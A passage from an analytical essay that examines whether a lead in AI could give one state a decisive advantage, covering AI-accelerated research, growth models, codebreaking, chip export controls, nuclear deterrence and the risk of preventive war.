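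People who expect a decisive advantage usually add an earlier step, recursive self-improvement, which could turn a few months' lead in AI models into a much larger one.

### AI that speeds up AI research

This step seems to have begun. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

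The true figure could be much lower. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. Five days after the report, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on expectations for future models.

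The acceleration in AI R&D is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. But Anthropic's unreleased models make the trend clear. A rival government that can test only released models may therefore underestimate how far ahead an American company is.

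If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. A model's capability depends on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficient the algorithms are. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips to run experiments on. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so a two- to threefold speed-up with the same chips needs four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

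How faster AI progress affects a national lead depends on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one and doubles its pace, while the Chinese company keeps its old pace. After a year, the American company has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese company one, so the lead has grown from six months to 18. But if both double their pace, the Chinese company needs only three months to reach where the American one is now.

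METR studied one company, so its finding cannot show which of these is happening. Chinese models are still only months behind, which is a reason to doubt that the gap has widened much, although it may be larger than it appears because some American models are unreleased.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

A lead in AI would matter far more if it made the leader's whole economy grow faster than other countries' economies. Whether it would do so depends on the kind of growth AI produces. Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is two years behind. If both grow by 30% a year, both become very rich, but the leader's economy stays 1.3² = 1.69 times as large as the follower's.

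Suppose that growth accelerates, so that the leader's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*) and the follower's is 1/(12 − *t*).

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio with steady 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.69 |
| 9.5 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 5 | 1.69 |

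The follower is two years behind throughout. It produces 0.4 in year 9.5, as the leader did in year 7.5. But each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the same two-year lag becomes a larger and larger gap in output. The leader's annual growth rate rises from 10% at the start to 200% in year 9.5, while the follower's rises from about 8% to 40%.

The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so real growth must slow before then. If the leader's output stopped rising in year 9.5, the follower would catch up in year 11.5. So even with accelerating growth, the leader has only about two years to make its advantage permanent.

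Very fast growth is not enough for dominance if rivals soon match it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that growth could reach tens of percent a year and that within a decade the leaders' GDP would "trounce" everyone else's. If a country grows by 30% a year for ten years while an equally large rival grows by 3%, it ends up about ten times as large as the rival. If the rival switches to 30% growth after two years, the first country ends up only about 60% larger.

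Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI could make economic growth accelerate, though it describes the paper as speculative. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into more workers. With AGI and good robots, it could spend that output on chips and machines that do the work. They would raise output further, allowing the country to buy more of them, and growth would speed up with each round. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

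A similar but very slow loop has existed before. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer argued that for most of history larger populations produced more inventions, which allowed populations to grow further. He compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, technology was most advanced in the Old World, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order of size. But those regions diverged because almost nothing passed between them for roughly 10,000 years, whereas modern countries trade with each other, read each other's research and steal each other's secrets.

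Because of trade, countries grow as blocs rather than individually. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if the other countries traded freely among themselves and excluded it. Forethought therefore concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. This precedent is weak because Britain's share peaked at only about 9%, around 1870, by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. An alliance could more plausibly outgrow the rest of the world, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

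No country makes everything it needs. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more of the most advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still be ahead afterwards, and it might accept a few bad months if its economy were doubling every year. It might not even have to stop trading, because a credible threat to do so would help it negotiate favourable terms.

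Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together. It also thinks a single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

To stay ahead after rivals had copied its technology, a leading country would need resources that they could not copy. Forethought suggests that these could come from space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest during a temporary lead could keep its advantage permanently. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system, and no country yet has the technology to claim resources on that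 scale.

The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally expected such machinery to take about a year to double just after AGI, though it now considers faster doubling more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, and its competitors would have plenty of time to respond.

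### Weapons, codebreaking and persuasion

A state with much better weapons might not need a larger economy to dominate others. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce swarms of autonomous drones, weapons of mass destruction a thousand times as powerful as existing ones, and hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's armed forces. Against a nuclear-armed rival, missile defences and ways to find submarines would matter most.

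Most weapons take a long time to go from design to deployment. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the US Marines declared their first squadron ready for combat in 2015. Better AI could save years of design work, but companies would still have to build the factories and pilots would still have to train. Bauschard's point that the country with the best model may not have the most robots already applies to the United States. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024, including 295,000 in China and about 34,000 in the United States. China could be a year behind in weapons design and still produce more drones than the United States.

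A lead in AI could become useful first in hacking and codebreaking, because they need no factories. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Neither attack affected systems in use.

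On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency then urged a faster move to post-quantum standards, which do not have these weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the time of the joint statement.

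For some time, then, the American government knew about flaws, not yet public, in codes that other countries relied on. There is no public evidence that it exploited them, and it is unclear from the statement whether anyone could use them to read real messages. But the episode shows how a lead held by private companies can become an advantage for their government. Washington could also choose whom to tell. It briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

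Even a large advantage in codebreaking has limits. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 countries. American analysts could read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, but Iran still held the American diplomats for 444 days. An advantage based on secret flaws also disappears when others learn of them. Two companies found the 2026 weaknesses independently, so a third might too. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to switch to the new standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. States that take longer will stay exposed.

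Attackers may also get powerful hacking tools without leading in AI. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They expected sophisticated hacking to become cheaper and more accessible. That would make hospitals and water plants less safe, but it would not give any one state a monopoly on hacking tools.

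A lead in models might matter less for persuasion than for other routes to dominance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Training and prompting models to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than making them larger did, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. A government with a slightly older model could therefore still persuade people effectively if it trained the model well for that purpose. A country whose companies supply most of the world's AI assistants could have more influence than one with the most capable model, because people would use its systems every day.

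### Why the best model may not be enough

CNAS would judge AGI by whether it does valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. AGI would probably pass this test for codebreaking, since an intelligence agency can easily afford $100,000. It might not pass for running an army or a steel industry, at least at first, because most of the cost is equipment and materials.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, rather than those that invented it. Before 1914 Germany dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economic power by using machine tools across its industries. In the 1980s Japan pulled ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected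 it to overtake the United States. It did not, Ding argues, partly because American businesses adopted computers more widely. He attributes these differences largely to skills, since a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to local uses.

On this view, China could gain more from AI than the United States even if its models stayed slightly worse. The Chinese government's AI+ initiative aims at this kind of adoption, and Brookings finds that chip shortages and official policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the strongest model. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects that the countries with the best models will not necessarily gain the most economically.

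The main weakness of Ding's argument is that it rests on technologies, such as machine tools and computers, that people took decades to learn to use. An AGI system might be able to rewrite a company's software, redesign its production lines and train its staff by itself. If so, the country that invented it might also be the first to spread it. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early AGI lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. In its account, this happens when capabilities, deployment and reinvestment strengthen one another, so a country that invents AGI but fails to deploy it does not gain this advantage.

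### Copying

Forethought considers the strongest objection to its argument to be that followers can copy the leader. They can skip the failed experiments and go straight to what worked, as Japan and later China did when they adopted Western technology in the 20th century. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, along with a graph showing that more computing time improved its answers. Competitors could tell from the graph alone that the approach was worth trying. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

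Spies can also help a follower catch up. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. An AI model may be easier to steal than a bomb, because it is a set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and steal those files. The United States could also be the follower, and CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

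A developer can distil a stronger model without breaking in, just by asking it a very large number of questions. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sources disagree about how much it helps. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official calls distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. A rival can distil only a model it can question, so an American company could protect its strongest systems by keeping them to itself, but it would then lose the revenue from selling them.

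Open-weight models spread even more easily, because their developers publish the files and cannot take them back. Any government with enough chips can run them, which limits how far a country without its own AI industry can fall behind in models. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and publishing them makes it harder for China to build a lead of its own.

Blocking all these routes would take a large and expensive effort by the leader's government. Forethought gives the example of German factories that use American AI to build robots. American companies would compete to sell Germany the AI, and Germany would end up with the robots and the ability to make more. Washington could ban the sales, but American companies would lose money and might lose the market to Chinese competitors. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only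 with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks an alliance that wants to exclude authoritarian states is the most likely to try.

### Can chip controls keep the gap open?

American policy concentrates on chips because they are much harder to copy than algorithms. A Chinese company can read about a new training method in an afternoon, but it cannot make the best chips without machines that ASML is not allowed to sell to it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

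Chips may matter more as AI takes over research. In Cotra's simple model, a laboratory with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing power makes discoveries about 32% as fast. If AI systems do the researchers' work, the labour also runs on chips, so the laboratory has a tenth of the labour too and makes discoveries only 10% as fast. On this model, the tenfold or larger gap in computing power that Lin Junyang described would imply a rapidly growing American lead. The main reason to expect a smaller lead is that rivals can copy American advances.

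Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid US controls on chip exports to China by renting the same chips in data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

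The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. In the growth example, if controls lengthened a follower's lag from six to 18 months, the leader's advantage would rise from 1.14 to 1.48 times the follower's output with steady growth of 30% a year. With accelerating growth, the advantage in year 9.5 would rise from 2 to 4 times.

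The older controls have clearly made computing power scarcer in China. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Chinese models have remained no more than some months behind. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. Smugglers also supplied many chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 CNAS report that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure.

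Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls, so these facts are compatible with a large effect or a small one. Shortages also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, which could make the controls less effective over time. Washington has also applied the controls inconsistently. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A year later Congress was considering stricter controls. The rule on remote access was then only weeks old, and its effect on Chinese models could only be forecast.

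## Could AI let one state disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

A state could lead the world in wealth, hacking and conventional weapons and still have little power over a rival that can destroy its cities. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but very little ability to coerce it. To dominate a nuclear power completely, a state must defeat its second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

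In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that a conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. AI that made a country ten times richer would not change this unless the country could also destroy its rival's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

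In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think AI might let one state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. They distinguish subnuclear dominance from a strategic monopoly, which they suggest might come from a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that locates every mobile launcher, or a missile shield. Aschenbrenner is more confident. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

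### Finding submarines and launchers

To disarm a nuclear-armed rival, an attacker has to do several difficult things at almost the same moment. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six: prevent the rival from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Silos are easy to find, but a rival can launch missiles from them within minutes.

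Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's surface wake in some conditions. Pimpale expects satellites with lasers to find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Neither method can follow a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need large numbers of underwater drones.

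Winter-Levy doubts that this would work well enough. Most underwater drones cannot stay out for long, and a navy can jam sensors or confuse them by playing recorded submarine noise underwater. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would be a disaster. But at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland to reach the open Atlantic. This advantage was never enough for a disarming strike, but it shows that a superpower can take years to fix a weakness in its deterrent.

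Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Russia and China can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks and driving faster. AI can also help them. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may improve deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine".

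### Why a 99% success rate is not enough

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all *n* launchers is 0.99ⁿ.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying all | Average number left | Success rate needed per launcher for a 99% chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 0.2 | 99.95% |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 99.99% |
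| 400 | 2% | 4 | 99.997% |

To have a 99% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker's chance of missing any given one must be no more than about 1 in 10,000. A small arsenal offers much less protection. Britain relies entirely on submarines and usually has only one or two on patrol, so an attacker who could find them would not need such high reliability. Russia and China are much harder targets, and a state that wanted to dominate the world would have to disarm both. If it had a 90% chance of disarming each, its chance of disarming both would be 81%.

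A weakness shared by all the launchers would make a disarming strike much more likely to succeed. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of disabling the rival's command system so that no launcher receives an order to fire. If that fails, it must destroy all 400 launchers individually, which has a 1.8% chance of success. Its overall chance is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.018), or about 90%, compared with about 2% without the attack on the command system. Adding launchers would hardly help the defender, because they would rely on the same command system.

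Relying on one shared weakness is also a larger gamble. If all 400 launchers survive or fail together, with a 1% chance of surviving, the average number left is still four. But the attacker has a 99% chance of facing no retaliation and a 1% chance of facing the entire arsenal.

### Disabling the command system

The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to defeat a command system, but the hardest to assess, because outsiders do not know what flaws these networks contain. An attacker cannot fully test its malware on the real networks, because the rival might detect the test and mistake it for the start of a war.

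Even a successful attack on the command system might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. The attacker would still have to find the submarines and launchers before their crews acted without new orders.

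Fearon expects states to protect their command systems by disconnecting them from other networks, encrypting radio messages heavily and giving sender and receiver printed tables of random codes. His trust in encryption looks less safe after the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. But there is no public sign that those weaknesses affect nuclear systems, and no amount of computing can break a code that is truly random, secret and used only once. The staff responsible for nuclear forces may be a weaker point. NTI (2025), a nuclear security nonprofit, warns of AI-enabled attacks on them, and Fearon admits he does not know what a country could do if AI learned to brainwash or blackmail them.

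### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence would let the attacker miss some launchers and still avoid being hit. Suppose that each of 400 launchers has a 1% chance of surviving and carries one warhead, and that the defence stops 90% of warheads. The defence raises the chance that no warhead gets through from 2% to 67%. But it would do much less against one surviving submarine with 200 warheads. Even if it had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping them all would be only 13%.

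No existing defence is close to that good. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China would travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive in roughly 30 minutes, often with decoys. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but could not block Russia's.

Pimpale argues that these obstacles are mainly a matter of cost, and that AI could remove them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses by trying to keep up. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence would win. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

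But the example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal, although a much richer country might then win by outspending its rival. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At the two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects those savings too, since much of the price of a specialised component covers design and testing.

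Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory in advance, as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 to attack airfields.

### How sure would a leader have to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike. The paper (2025) uses π for the chance that the strike works, *D* for the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* for the cost of the strike itself. The strike breaks even when the prize is worth

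*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is small enough to ignore, an attack with a 37% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. At a 99% chance, the prize need only be worth about 1% of that damage, and an ambitious leader might think world domination is worth far more than that. The formula is therefore reassuring only if leaders cannot be confident of success.

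Fearon gives a good reason to think that leaders could not be sure a disarming strike would work, even with AI. Such a strike depends on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together against the real target. AI could improve simulations of the strike, but it would be very hard to tell whether they had become accurate or just more convincing. Suppose advisers tell a president that a strike has a 99% chance of working, but the president thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that their whole model is wrong and the strike would fail. The chance of success then falls to 89%, and the gain from success would have to be about 12 times as large to justify the strike.

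The formula also treats every failed strike as equally bad, but strategists disagree about whether that is right. Most academics who study deterrence think that even a few surviving weapons would do unacceptable damage. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which assumes that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If AI let the United States destroy 295 of a rival's 300 weapons, the United States would not have a strategic monopoly, but its threats might become more believable. This is a gap in the argument that deterrence will survive AI, because a state could gain some power to coerce its rivals long before it could disarm them completely.

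Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 that deterrence is still likely to hold in most circumstances. A government that only has to create doubt has an easier task than one that has to find every weapon. Many measures that create doubt, such as nets and decoys, do not require advanced AI.

### Methods that nobody has foreseen

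The best reply to these arguments is that a superintelligence might find a method no human has thought of. Hendrycks and his co-authors list such "unknown unknowns" among possible superweapons. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND make the point more cautiously. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), testimony drawn from their joint work, Mitre told a Senate subcommittee that the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon" might give the first state to build AGI a large advantage. He presented this as one of five problems governments should prepare for, and did not predict that it would happen.

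In reply to Mitre and Predd, Fearon argues that wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He thinks that if debaters can credit AI with any power that physics allows, they can invent a new threat to defeat every defence, and no policy makes sense. He therefore looks for limits on what AI could do. For example, an AI system cannot predict a general's coin toss in a private room, because it lacks the information. Geist goes further and argues that some problems in finding all of an enemy's nuclear weapons are too complex for any computer to solve. That is less convincing, because an attacker needs only a solution that is good enough against a particular enemy, not a perfect general one.

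Patell and Guest (2026) report in *Demonstrating Restraint* that another sceptical researcher, Coates, considers a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) unlikely even if only one state has powerful AI, because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. They list Coates's manuscript as forthcoming, and it does not seem to have appeared yet, so other researchers cannot check the argument.

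Experts sometimes fail to foresee a new weapon. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and began working out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. But building a bomb took another 12 years and an enormous industrial effort, and Soviet spies learned of the project before it succeeded.

AI might find unforeseen ways to disarm a rival, so there is good reason not to rule out a disarming strike and to check nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI might exploit. That possibility alone does not establish how likely such a method is or when it might arrive, so it cannot justify a plan that depends on having one. AI might also find unforeseen ways to hide weapons, although a state with much better AI would have an advantage in finding both kinds of method.

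Much depends on whether the defender has time to respond. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that rapid AI-driven science could overtake a deterrent that changes this slowly. The defender would see an attacker placing millions of sensors in the ocean, but might get no warning of software that finds submarines in data the attacker already collects. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could leave a deterrent vulnerable for a time, though they expect the attacker's own tests, military planning and political doubts to delay any strike.

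### When leaders wrongly believe they are vulnerable

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if a disarming strike remains impossible. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". AI makes such unfounded fears more likely, because a government cannot count a rival's AI capabilities as it counts missiles. Two of the same researchers argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that an adversary can find nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence.

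Suppose a leader receives a warning of an attack and must decide whether to launch at once or wait. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake, which we count as 100 units of harm, and waiting during a real attack would do *L* units of harm. Launching looks better if the chance that the warning is real exceeds 100/(100 + *L*). A leader who trusts the country's submarines to survive loses little by waiting, so if *L* is 1, the warning has to be more than 99% certain. A leader who fears losing the whole arsenal might put *L* at 50, which lowers the threshold to 67%. If a warning is 90% likely to be real, the first leader waits and the second launches, despite the one-in-ten chance of a false alarm.

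This calculation depends only on what the leader believes, so a false belief is as dangerous as a true one. Such beliefs can also change what governments do before a crisis. Pimpale expects worried states to build more weapons and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an attack. They might also let junior officers launch without orders from the capital, in case hackers cut communications. That would make retaliation more certain, but it would also increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

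AI in warning systems could reduce or increase the danger from false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for missile launches and reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. AI might recognise such errors sooner by comparing data from many sensors. But it would have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an officer might not understand why it had raised an alarm. An officer who believed that the enemy's AI had already disabled most of their country's weapons would also have less reason than Petrov to dismiss a warning of a small attack.

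SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) likewise finds that AI can improve warning but also speeds up decisions and creates new vulnerabilities. Horowitz (2026) is more optimistic and argues that AI need not increase the risk of nuclear escalation. In his view, the more confident states are in their ability to launch a second strike, the less likely they are to adopt AI in dangerous ways. The same reasoning suggests that a state losing confidence in its deterrent would be the most tempted to automate.

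In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would follow such a rule, especially a weaker state that was falling further behind. Because the rule covers only the final decision, states could also still use AI in the systems that detect an attack and alert leaders to it.

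## Could a bid for dominance start a war?

A government whose nuclear deterrent works today may still attack a rival because it fears what the rival will be able to do in a few years. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War. Moltke was arguing for preventive war, begun now to avoid facing a stronger rival later, and a bid for AI dominance could give other states the same reason to attack.

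### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some peaceful bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason governments sometimes fail to reach such a bargain is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. The declining state may therefore fight now, even though both states would be better off if it could trust the promise.

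Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger of war comes from large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can keep the peace during a slow shift by making a concession each year, but in a sudden shift, everything it can offer that year may be worth less than what its rival is about to lose.

Suppose two states compete for a prize, such as influence over Asia, that yields 1 unit a year. Each state values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 units. One state is close to building superintelligence. If its rival fights now, the rival has an even chance of winning the whole prize permanently, so fighting is worth 5 units minus its losses from the war.

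If the rival waits, the most the leader can offer it is all of this year's prize, worth 1. After that, the rival gets nothing if the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Otherwise, it gets its usual half share, worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 today. If the leader gains a DSA with probability *p*, waiting is worth at most 1 + 4.5(1 − *p*) to the rival.

| Chance that the leader gains a DSA | Most the rival can get by waiting | War pays if it costs less than | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
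|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 4 | 7% |
| 50% | 3.25 | 1.75 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.4 | None |
| 10% | 5.05 | Never pays | None |

The last column covers a more limited attack, which stops the leader's project and leaves the prize evenly shared. A permanent half share is also worth 5, so the same cost limits apply. The assumed costs are 0.5 for the attack itself and another 50 for a nuclear war, five times the value of the whole prize. A government that was certain its rival would gain a DSA would still accept a 7% chance of nuclear war to prevent it. A government that put the chance of a DSA below about 11% would not attack even if there were no risk of nuclear war.

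The leader could remove the danger if it could bind itself to keep sharing the prize equally. Waiting would then be worth 5 to its rival, as much as a war that did no damage. But once the leader had a DSA, no outsider could pressure it to keep its word.

### The argument for racing, seen from Beijing

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, Chinese and Russian leaders would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres and chip factories. Amodei's hopes for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" have already given them reason to worry.

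Katzke and Futerman think that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing to build it, and the United States would lose its main reason to race.
- The United States might hide its progress. This would be hard, because a rival can watch electricity use, construction, chip purchases and the movements of researchers.
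- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. That requires a very close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

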